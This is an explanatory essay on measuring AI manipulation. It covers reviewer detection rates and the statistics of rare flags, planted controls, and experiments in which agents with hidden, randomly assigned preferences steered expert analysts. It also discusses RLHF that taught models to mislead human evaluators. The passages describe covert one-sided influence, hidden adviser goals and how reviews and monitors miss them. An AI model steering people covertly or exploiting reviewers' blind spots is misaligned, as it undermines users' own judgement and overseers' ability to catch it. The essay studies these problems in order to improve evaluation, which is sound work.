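Anthropic mostly relies on automated scoring for persuasion, though its policy experts also read conversations on sensitive subjects. In the company's September 2026 card, these experts report that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than Mythos 5 to promise users unconditional availability or present itself as a confidant. This matters because undue influence often grows out of trust. But the card's account of this review doesn't mention blinding, and a reviewer who knows which model is newer may be quicker to see an improvement.

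Anthropic's biology tests show that a developer can organise detailed human scoring when it considers the risk serious enough. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the Fable 5.2 card, graders scored reports by teams working with the model, including a feasibility score out of 10. They also estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. Manipulation lacks an equally clear standard, so human scoring is harder to design, and it is more important to publish who the reviewers are and how they score.

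Privacy is a weak reason to withhold this information. Staufer and colleagues suggest that developers could anonymise details of testers' backgrounds and report them as totals. In one paragraph, without identifying anyone, a system card could state how many reviewers there were, their fields and political views, whether they knew which model's outputs they were reading, and how well they agreed before discussion.

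## How many manipulative outputs a reviewer will catch

A reviewer who reads outputs for manipulation is a detector, like a smoke alarm, and can fail by missing a real case or by raising a false alarm. Agreement between reviewers doesn't show how often either happens. Four quantities do:

- Sensitivity is the share of truly manipulative outputs that the reviewer flags.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that the reviewer flags.
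- The base rate is the share of all outputs that are truly manipulative.
- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are truly manipulative.

Precision depends on the reviewer's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, and on the model's base rate of manipulative outputs under the test conditions.

### Twelve true flags and 99 false ones

Suppose a model writes 2,000 answers about pension funds, and 1% of them are manipulative. A reviewer catches 60% of the manipulative answers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

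| | Reviewer flags | Reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Harmless | 99 | 1,881 | 1,980 |
| Total | 111 | 1,889 | 2,000 |

Of the 111 answers the reviewer flags, 12 are manipulative, a precision of about 11%. The rest are false alarms, even though the reviewer judges 95% of harmless answers correctly. Harmless answers outnumber manipulative ones 99 to 1, so the 5% of harmless answers that are wrongly flagged outnumber the manipulative answers the reviewer catches.

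With sensitivity s, false-alarm rate f and base rate b, the general formula is:

precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The same reviewer would have a precision of 92% if half the answers were manipulative, 57% if a tenth were, and 1.2% if one in a thousand were. A precision figure from a test set full of manipulation therefore doesn't apply to ordinary use. Akbulut and colleagues measured 92.8% precision for their grader on clear examples, and that figure would fall if the tactics were rarer.

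The raw number of flags is also misleading. The reviewer flagged 5.55% of the answers, more than five times the true rate. Testers who know the reviewer's error rates can correct for this. They subtract the false-alarm rate f from the share flagged, then divide by s − f, where s is the share of manipulative answers the reviewer catches. Here that gives 0.0055 / 0.55, or 1%. But when manipulation is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can greatly change the result. If the testers believed the false-alarm rate was 4% instead of 5%, they would estimate a base rate of 2.8%.

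A second reviewer could recheck the 111 flagged answers. If they had the same error rates as the first reviewer and made mistakes independently, about 7 true flags and 5 false ones would remain. Precision would rise to 59%, but the review would find only 7 of the 20 manipulative answers. The 8 that the first reviewer missed would still be among the 1,889 answers that nobody rechecked.

### How detection fares when manipulation is rare

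Srivastav and colleagues measured error rates for automated graders and examined what those rates would mean when manipulation is rare. They divided covert influence into ten categories, including emotional manipulation, commercial manipulation and strategic vagueness, which means avoiding any commitment. They set up small language models to manipulate users on certain subjects and answer normally on others. One setup promoted Mercedes whenever a user asked about cars, and another made users feel guilty about food. This produced answers to 4,000 prompts. About half of the answers were manipulative, and the researchers knew which ones.

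With instructions that described the category to look for, GPT-4.1 missed 12% of the manipulative answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. With instructions to look for manipulation in general, it missed 20% and wrongly flagged 19%. The general instructions are closer to a real review, where nobody knows in advance which tactic a model will use.

The table shows four of the graders under the general instruction. The last column applies the precision formula to the published averages, with a base rate of 1%.

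| Grader | Manipulative answers missed | False-alarm rate | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 10% | 7% |
| o3 | 52% | 3% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2% | 66% | 1.5% |

The o3 model has the best precision because it flags so few answers, but it misses more than half of the manipulative ones. Opus 4 misses almost none, but it also flags two-thirds of the harmless answers, which someone would then have to reread.

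The averages also hide large differences between types of manipulation. Under the general instruction, GPT-4.1 missed 10% of the emotional manipulation but 96% of the strategic vagueness, and o3 missed all of the vagueness. When the instructions described vagueness, GPT-4.1 missed only 23% of it. A grader that hasn't been told to look for evasion can easily mistake it for ordinary caution. A longer list of definitions only partly solves this. Given all ten at once, GPT-4.1 missed just 9% of the manipulation but wrongly flagged 29% of the harmless answers.

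Srivastav and colleagues consider this a best case for detection, because the manipulation was overt and fitted into a single reply. They conclude that bans on manipulative AI, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, are hard to enforce with current methods. They acknowledge that their figures may overstate false alarms, because an answer that is clean in one category can contain manipulation from another. Developers now have newer graders, although GPT-5.4 did slightly worse overall than the older GPT-4.1.

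The study provides only limited evidence of how well human reviewers would do. Three AI security researchers, two of whom co-wrote the study, labelled 400 of the answers without knowing the correct labels. Their majority verdict was right about 95% of the time, but they knew which category to look for. If 1% of outputs were manipulative, even a reviewer who caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would be right about only 16% of the outputs they flagged.

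### What an empty result rules out

Suppose the reviewers read n outputs and flag none. Each output has a probability of b × s of being manipulative and getting caught, so the probability that the reviewers catch nothing is (1 − b × s)ⁿ. The highest base rate reasonably compatible with an empty result is the one that makes this probability 5%. For small values of b × s, the expression is close to e^(−n × b × s), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. The upper 95% limit is therefore:

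b ≈ 3 / (n × s)

If a reviewer flags none of 300 outputs, the upper limit on the rate of manipulation is 1% for a perfect reviewer and 2% for one who catches half of the manipulative outputs. The true rate could be zero, but at any rate above the limit, the reviewer would probably have flagged something.

Medical researchers use the version that assumes a perfect detector, called the rule of three. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, if none of the n patients in a trial has a side effect, and n is greater than 30, the upper limit on the side effect's probability is 3/n. It also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, and dividing the limit by s is one way to adjust for that. Vets face a similar problem in showing that a herd is free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom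 from infection* explains that absolute proof would require a perfect test on every animal. Proof is even harder to get for a language model, because it can always write another output.

The formula assumes that the outputs are independent, but they often aren't. A tester might get 300 outputs by running 30 scenarios ten times each, and a scenario that gives the model no reason to manipulate will probably produce ten harmless answers. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) describes a correction for animals from the same herd. It divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of animals sampled from each herd and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 if they are no more alike than animals from different herds to 1 if they are identical. If ρ were 0.2 for the ten answers to each scenario, the 300 outputs would be equivalent to about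 107 independent ones. The upper limit would rise to 2.8% with a perfect reviewer and 5.6% with one who catches half of the manipulative outputs.

A review that ends with no flags is also a reason to question the reviewer. Someone with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 15 of 300 harmless outputs, and would have a one in five million chance of flagging none. If there are no flags, either the reviewer rarely flags anything or the flags were removed in a later discussion. Both are likely to lower sensitivity, so s has to be the sensitivity of the whole procedure, including the discussion.

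Showing that manipulation is very rare requires reviewing many outputs. If reviewers catch half of the manipulative outputs, they would have to read 60,000 outputs and find no manipulation to rule out a rate above one in 10,000. At a 5% false-alarm rate, they would also wrongly flag about 3,000 outputs, and someone would have to check each one.

### Why extra reviewers may not help

Adding reviewers helps only if they don't all miss the same cases. If three reviewers each miss 40% of manipulative outputs and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 6.4% of cases (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they miss the same cases because they share a blind spot, all three will miss 40%, and the two extra reviewers will catch nothing that the first one didn't.

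Even with independent mistakes, the benefit depends on how many flags an output needs before it counts. For the 2,000 answers about pension funds, the results would be:

| Rule | Manipulative answers caught, out of 20 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 12 | 99 | 11% |
| Any of three reviewers flags it | 19 | 282 | 6% |
| At least two of three flag it | 13 | 14 | 47% |

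Treating an output as manipulative if any of the three reviewers flags it catches nearly all the manipulation, but produces almost three times as many false alarms as a single reviewer would. Requiring two flags removes most of the false alarms and catches barely more manipulation than one reviewer would. If the three reviewers made identical mistakes, every row of the table would match the first.

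Real reviewers will fall between these extremes. Suppose 30% of manipulative answers fool everyone, and each reviewer independently misses one in seven of the others. Each reviewer still misses 40% overall, but two together miss 31.4% and three miss 30.2%. The third reviewer adds very little, and more reviewers would add even less, because the miss rate can't fall below 30%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this overlap for automated graders. Nine models from seven families judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Dividing 9 by 1 + 8 × 0.391 gives 2.18, so the nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.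 When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected under independence.

Automated graders from different companies can still make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten graders provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and shared errors persisted across model families and prompt styles. People's errors seem to overlap less. Kohli's figures for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on three sets of questions. This is a reason to keep people on a review panel even when automated graders are individually as accurate.

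None of these tasks involved manipulation. Reviewers' misses could well overlap more when they check for it, because a persuasive answer persuades many readers for the same reasons. A developer who reports that three experts passed every output should therefore use the whole panel's sensitivity in the formula rather than assume it is 93.6%.

### When training makes errors harder to see

A reviewer's sensitivity also depends on the model, and the model's training can lower it. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate answers, a scoring program learns to imitate their ratings, and the developer trains the model to get high scores. If people approve of some wrong answers because those answers sound right, the model may learn to write more of them.

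*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about long stories and with programming problems. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge whether answers were correct, without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after the training. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the students had ten. For the stories, the researchers used two scoring programs, one built for that task and one from general chat ratings.

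| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific scoring | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general scoring | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models at the tasks. Afterward, they invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple checks the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

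With the task-specific scoring, the share of wrong answers that readers caught fell from 59% to 35%. If the share of manipulative outputs they catch fell as much and testers kept using the old figure, then after finding no manipulation in 300 outputs, testers would report an upper limit of 1.7% on the manipulation rate when they should report 2.9%.

Later work has cast doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, found that the code cut the stories so short that about 87% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The scoring program didn't receive the story at all, so the model could raise its score only by making its answers sound right. When they supplied the full stories, used a newer model and changed the prompts, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%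 during training.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the story from the scoring program on purpose, to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text. They added that cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software. Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the experiment with human readers. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the model's score no longer rose as its accuracy fell, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation.

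The criticism seems right about the cause. Training on such incomplete information isn't a fair model of what a large developer does, and the measured effect is probably too large. But the results from human reviewers still show that their sensitivity can drop by a third or more when training rewards answers for looking right. The critics also accept that optimising for users' approval has misled people in real products.

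### Measuring sensitivity with planted controls

Reviewers' sensitivity can differ from one model to the next, so testers should measure it in each review with planted controls. If reviewers flag 24 of 40 planted manipulative answers, their estimated sensitivity is 60%, but because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 74%. If they flag none of 300 outputs from the model, the upper limit on the base rate is 1.7% at 60% sensitivity and 2.2% at 45%.

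The proportion of controls matters as well as the number, because people miss more when there is less to find. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that didn't into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of the scans the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Part of the difference may be because the sitting was obviously an experiment, but laboratory searches show the same pattern. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes one in which people missed 7% of targets that appeared half the time, 16% of those that appeared a tenth of the time and 30% of those that appeared a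 hundredth of the time.

Nobody has shown that experts reading text miss more manipulation when it is rare, but they plausibly would, since someone who has passed 200 harmless answers in a row will expect the next one to be harmless. If so, a test set in which half the answers are planted would overstate how much manipulation reviewers catch in a real review. Testers can avoid this by making planted answers rare, but if these make up 2% of the set, including 40 of them requires 2,000 answers. Planting them more often might help keep reviewers alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, in visual search, bursts of common targets with feedback helped people find rare ones but also led to more false alarms.

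A more serious objection is that planted manipulation may be cruder than the real kind. Testers plant tactics they already know, but a model that has picked up a slant in training may express it in ways they wouldn't think of. A similar problem has appeared in tests on code. Other researchers had built a detector that read a model's internal activity and was almost perfect at spotting programs that a model had been deliberately trained to sabotage. Wen and colleagues found that a similar detector did no better than chance on faulty programs from their own training, where nobody had planted anything. These detectors were automated, but human reviewers could have the same problem.

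If reviewers catch 60% of planted answers but only 20% of the model's own manipulation, and they flag none of 300 outputs, the upper limit on the manipulation rate is 5% instead of 1.7%. Testers can reduce this problem by reporting separately how often reviewers catch blatant and subtle planted answers. They can also plant real outputs from withdrawn models, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o. Training produced these faults without testers designing them, although reviewers who remember the episode may find them easier to spot than new ones.

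## Why experts can miss influence that contains no error

The manipulation that testers plant in a review often contains an error, such as a false figure or an invented deadline. But a model can also steer people with accurate facts and sound arguments, and a reviewer looking for mistakes will find none. The best evidence that such influence works on experts comes from a trial Anthropic published in October 2026.

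### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

People usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, as Anthropic notes in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what causes what. Each analysed the same data with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, and then recommended a policy.

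The task concerned a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for its members. Its board was deciding whether to extend the service to all farms or end it, and wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. The board hadn't defined productivity, so the analysts had to, and they also had to make three other choices about method. Each choice was between two defensible options, but it could change the estimated gain by several percentage points.

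For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. The agent was secretly instructed to raise the choice when the analysis reached it and to make the strongest honest case for its option. It was forbidden to lie, invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it was allowed to change its position if the evidence clearly favoured the other option.

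Turner (2026) describes the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*. The share of analysts who chose the option their agent favoured comes from a Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

| Choice | Options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more | 90% |
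| Comparison | Compare changes over time in farms that did and didn't join, or compare the two groups directly and adjust for their differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | Only those enrolled, or the whole membership | 81% |

Across the four choices, analysts picked the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Because some would have picked it anyway, the researchers compared how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it with how often they chose it when the agent favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points, so the coin flip that decided which option the agent favoured determined roughly 72% of the choices. The coin flip would match the analyst's own choice half the time, which suggests that about 36% of choices differed from what the analyst would have chosen alone, provided the agent had no effect on the rest.

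Having a view beforehand gave analysts only limited protection. In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent spoke. The analyst then switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. Those percentages are consistent with 12 of 20 cases and 1 of 18. With so few cases, the true rate of switching after disagreement could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan before turning to the agent. The agent argued for different options on two of the choices, and the analyst told it to go with its recommendation.

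The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation, where its effect was smaller. According to 新智元, 54% of analysts recommended extending the service when the agent favoured that, and 36% when it didn't. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the effect at 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant at the usual 5% cut-off (p = 0.069). The researchers also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that their own estimate contradicted. That effect was 23 points and also not significant (p = 0.110).

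The weaker result on the recommendation isn't very reassuring, because the analyst's estimate and the board's threshold largely determined the recommendation, and the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the preferences assigned to the agent on those four choices predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The 82% may be too high, since a prediction worked out afterwards on so few people can fit chance patterns in the data. But it makes sense that an agent that influences the measurements will also influence the conclusion.

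### How far the trial can be generalised

The most obvious limit of the trial is that the researchers told the agent to take sides. An ordinary agent might lay out both options, or have no preference between them, but it probably would have preferences. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, says that an agent with no assigned preference chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Many teams using the same model could therefore reach the same answer and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation, though this result doesn't show that an ordinary agent would argue for its choices as hard as the agents in the trial did.

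The trial also used only one task and synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and almost a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. A career farm adviser might have had a firmer opinion about yield per hectare. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. This is only weak evidence that expertise doesn't help, because a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference between novices and veterans.

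The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result, and registering late is a weaker safeguard. The delay hardly matters for the 72-point effect, which would be difficult to produce by choosing an analysis, but it matters more for results near the cut-off.

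Working without AI isn't an obvious remedy either. Eleven other analysts chose not to use the agent, and six of them made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used it. The eleven also took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used the agent. But they weren't a random group, and analysts who avoid AI may differ from others in ways that affect their work. With only 11 of them, the true error rate could be anything from 28% to 79%. The comparison suggests that giving up the agent may lead to slower work and more serious errors, but it doesn't establish how large these effects are.

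The analysts may also have acted reasonably. If both options are defensible, following a capable colleague's preference saves time and may do no harm. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along", and if manipulation is defined as requiring bad reasons, the agent may not have manipulated anyone. Whether its influence was undue depends partly on whether the analysts would object if they learned about the coin. The cooperative would have good reason to object, because it was paying for an expert's judgement and got one that depended heavily on a coin flip.

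### True facts with something left out

A reviewer can check a statement by looking it up, but an omission is harder to catch because the reviewer has to think of the missing fact or option before checking whether it matters.

Suppose the agent recommends measuring crop yield per hectare, saying that farmers understand this measure, the cooperative has good records of it, and other studies use it. All three claims could be true. But suppose the advice service leads a farm to spend 10% more on fertiliser, labour and fuel, and the farm grows 4% more on the same land. Its yield per hectare rises by 4%, which meets the board's threshold, but its yield per unit of cost falls by about 5%, which suggests that the service did harm. A reader who checks the agent's three claims would not learn that the result depends on which measure is used.

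The agents in the trial rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. According to KIberblick, the researchers attribute the agents' influence to "making the case for only one option". On 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) found that even careful expert reviewers can miss this kind of slant in analyses written by AI agents. The researchers gave the agents opposing beliefs about four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee is good for health. They gave both sides the same data and told them to analyse it rigorously, without asking for a particular result. Agents with opposing beliefs still tended to reach different and often opposite conclusions, even when the researchers had shuffled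 the immigration data so that it contained no real relationship.

Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields then judged 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each. They didn't know which belief an agent had started with, or that an AI had done the work. For 31 of the 40, at least two of the three reviewers found no major error. The analyses that passed came from both sides of each question.

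The reviewers' verdict was reasonable for the question they had to answer, which was whether an analysis contained an error serious enough to make its estimate untrustworthy. Nobody asked them whether the analysis favored one side. They also read structured summaries that left out the rejected analyses, so they could not see what else the agent had tried. The result is strong evidence that a search for errors can miss slanted work, but much weaker evidence about reviewers who are looking for slant and have the full record.

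### The first suggestion as an anchor

People's judgements tend to stay close to the first number or proposal they hear. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this effect, called anchoring, in 1974. In their best-known example, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The wheel obviously had nothing to do with the answer, but the median estimate was 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65.

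Experience doesn't necessarily prevent anchoring. The Transmitter, a science news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years' experience, but the prices influenced them as strongly as they influenced undergraduates. The students admitted that the listed price had affected them, while the agents largely denied it and pointed to the property's features, the neighbourhood and their own judgement.

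Claude Code stated its preference before the analyst took a position on 77% of decisions, so it had many chances to anchor the analyst's judgement. KIberblick suggests anchoring as an explanation, and it probably played some part. But the agent also gave reasons, and the researchers didn't randomise who spoke first, so this trial can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of the arguments. Analysts who had already stated a view still switched in most of the cases where the agent disagreed, so the order can't explain the whole effect.

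Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Radiologists may have been less swayed than the analysts because they form their own impression from the scan, while many of the analysts had no opinion about how to weight farms until the agent offered one. If so, experts are most open to influence on questions they haven't thought about yet.

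A reviewer who reads a model's answer before forming a view is in the analysts' position. In the slanted comparison of pension funds, the reviewer first sees fund A described as the cheap fund that "kept 76% of its value", and may judge the rest of the answer by that description. Reviewers could instead write their own comparison from the fact sheets before reading the model's, which would make missing or reworded facts easier to notice. Relying on this alone would be risky, given that 60% of the analysts switched.

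### Arguments that readers adopt as their own

After the task, the researchers asked each analyst why they had chosen one option over the other. The analysts could not look back at their conversations. In their answers, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. When asked whose recommendation it was, 52% said it was more their own than the agent's.

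The first two figures are easy to overinterpret. A good reason for using yield per hectare is still good if an agent thought of it first. The analysts were asked for their reasons, not the sources of those reasons, so someone might have repeated the agent's argument while knowing where it came from. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately, so they hadn't lost track of what they had done.

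Analysts rated their confidence in the recommendation on a scale where 0 meant it was little better than a coin toss and 100 meant they would stake their professional reputation on it. Those who had followed the agent on all four choices averaged 71, and those who had departed from it at least once averaged 73. A manager reading the reports could not have told from the explanations or the stated confidence whether the judgement was the analyst's or the agent's.

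Writing out an argument may strengthen its effect on the writer. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text favouring one side. The assistant affected what these people wrote and also shifted the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Someone who finishes a sentence that the assistant began has put the argument in their own post, and might then treat the opinion as their own.

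People can also approve of advice that has steered them badly. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 participants consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones, and participants rated the options before and after the conversation. One adviser was neutral, a second had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, and a third had the same goal plus a set of established influence tactics.

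The two advisers with hidden goals made the odds that someone would prefer the worse option about five to eight times as high. The shift was as large as 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. Yet between 76% and 87% of participants called these advisers helpful, depending on the adviser and the type of decision. The neutral adviser was rated helpful by more participants, 97.5% for financial decisions and 87.2% for emotional ones, but the difference was too small to tell good advice from bad by users' approval.

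This experiment is less relevant to error-free influence than the analysts' trial, because some of the worse options had faults that a careful reader could have caught, such as exaggerated benefits or a product that didn't exist. The experiment shows that people can miss influence even when it contains errors, if they expect the adviser to be on their side.

A reviewer who has been persuaded by an answer will have good-sounding reasons for their verdict. For example, a reviewer might pass the slanted answer because it "rightly stresses charges, which are the one thing a saver can control". That may be the reviewer's considered opinion, or it may have come from the answer. Asking reviewers whether the text influenced them would reveal very little, judging by the estate agents' denials. Comparing their opinion of the funds before and after reading would be more informative.

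### Small pushes that add up

A reviewer usually judges one output at a time, and a bias can be too small to notice in any one of them. Suppose an analysis involves five equally important choices, each of which can favour extending the advice service or ending it, and the option favoured by more choices wins. If each choice is a fair coin toss, extension wins half the time. If an agent raises the probability that each choice favours extension from 50% to 60%, each choice would still look like an ordinary judgement call, but extension would win 68% of the time with five choices and about 85% of the time with 25.

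The trial may understate this danger. Because the researchers flipped a separate coin for each choice, the agent often pushed the same analyst in both directions, and some of its pushes cancelled out. A model that favored one conclusion could push the same way every time. It would not need a plan to do this, since a habit picked up in training would have the same effect.

Miao and colleagues observed this kind of accumulation. Their agents worked in ten rounds, trying ten statistical models in each and using the earlier results to decide what to try next. Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but the gap then widened from round to round. One agent that opposed immigration saw a negative association between immigration and support for welfare and took it as evidence. An agent that favoured immigration got much the same result, but attributed it to differences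 between countries and decided to adjust for them. Either response could be sound statistical practice.

At the end, each agent chose one of its 100 analyses to report, and this widened the gap again. Reviewers who saw only the reported analysis couldn't know that the agent had looked at 99 others, or how it had chosen which one to report.

Miao and colleagues propose comparing a reported result with the range of results that other reasonable analyses would give. Their "m-value" is the probability that another plausible analysis would support a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They use agents to run and record these analyses, each of which took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68 in their experiment. They applied the method to a study in which 42 teams of human researchers had analysed the same immigration data, and found that 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme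 5% of the range. If the teams had chosen their methods without regard to the results, about 5% should have.

The method works only if the comparison set is fair. If the agents that generate the alternatives share a preference, the range of alternatives will shift toward it and a slanted result will look normal. This could happen, since Claude Code made the same five choices in 91% of runs when nobody assigned it a side. Testers would do better to generate alternatives with models from several companies and add some from people.

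### Users at work and reviewers on the lookout

The main objection to applying these findings to expert reviewers is that the analysts weren't acting as reviewers. They had a job to finish, an agent that was generally useful, and no reason to suspect it. KIberblick reports that none of them guessed that someone had set the agent's position. A reviewer in a manipulation test, by contrast, knows that the output may be manipulative, has no stake in the recommendation, and works from a rubric. The reviewer may also have the hidden instructions.

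These differences ought to help. Srivastav and colleagues tested an automated grader that missed far less strategic vagueness once its instructions described that tactic. But the manipulation in that study was overt, and the analysts' agent used no overt manipulation.

Expertise can also make people more careful while they work. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, reports on 20 professionals who used an AI agent to complete a data-science test that a large US company uses in hiring. People who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts completed less, but they more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output. But they were guarding against invalid work, and experts checking for that would have found little to object to in the trial, where both options were valid.

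A warning about bias may not protect people from its influence. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total, using assistants that suggested text favouring one side of a public question. Participants' attitudes moved towards that side. Warning them beforehand that the assistant might be biased did not prevent the shift, and telling them afterwards did not undo it. The participants warned beforehand were closer to a reviewer's situation than those in the analysts' trial, because they had a reason to be suspicious. But they were still writers with a post to finish. A general warning also gives much less guidance than a rubric, and a change in someone's attitude doesn't show that they would have failed to flag the text.

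Professionals who are actively searching for something can also be misled. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professional readers of mammograms worked with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used the software, apparently because its suggestions drew them away from what they would otherwise have seen. Six people is a small group, and a missed tumour is a clear error, unlike a one-sided argument, but the result is some evidence that vigilance is not sufficient protection.

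The evidence about users is fairly strong. Competent professionals can follow an honest, one-sided argument on most of the choices in a task, and their own accounts often won't reveal it. The evidence about briefed reviewers is indirect, and the problem could be much larger for some kinds of influence than for others. With the trial's transcripts and a rubric that included the question "Did the agent explain the case for the other option?", a reviewer would probably catch most of the one-sided arguments. A preference that appears only across many answers, or an assumption that the reviewer shares, would be much harder to catch in a single transcript.

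Researchers could test this with materials like those from the trial. They would give experts some transcripts in which the agent argued for one option and others in which it presented both. Half the experts would look for errors and half for one-sidedness, and all would record their own preferences before and after reading. Comparing what the two groups flagged would show how much telling experts to look for one-sidedness improves detection, and the changes in preference would show whether the experts who noticed the slant also resisted it.

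Such a test should also count false alarms. People often ask an expert for a recommendation because they don't want a survey of the options, so a reviewer who flags every answer that argues for one side would flag a lot of good advice.

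## Measuring the effect on people

An experiment on people can detect influence that no reviewer has noticed. If savers who talk to a model choose fund A more often than similar savers who don't, and chance can't explain the difference, the model has influenced them, even if its answers look fair.

### Beliefs before and after

A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Ask each person for their view on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how strongly they prefer fund A.
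2. Assign people at random to talk to the model or to a control.
3. Ask for their view again.
4. Offer them a real choice, such as putting a small sum of money into one of the funds.

Recording people's views at the start shows who changed sides and helps researchers separate the model's effect from the large differences people begin with, though randomisation alone would make the groups comparable. Including a real choice matters because when people report their views by moving a slider, their answer has no consequences for them.

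The meaning of the result depends on the control. Comparing the model with a chat about gardening measures the whole effect of the conversation. The same model could look powerful in that comparison but weak when compared with the one-sided information cards that Akbulut and colleagues used.

### Reading an odds ratio

Researchers often report yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone changed sides, as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose 30% of people change sides after reading cards and 45% do after talking to a model. The odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, with the cards and 0.45/0.55, or 0.82, with the model. The odds ratio is 0.82/0.43, or about 1.9.

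An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the model and the control, and one below 1 means that the model did worse. If 30% of people change sides with the control, an odds ratio of 1.9 means that about 45% do with the model, which is 1.5 times the control rate, not 1.9 times. If 5% change sides with the control, the same ratio means that only about 9% do with the model, so the ratio alone doesn't show how many people the model affected.

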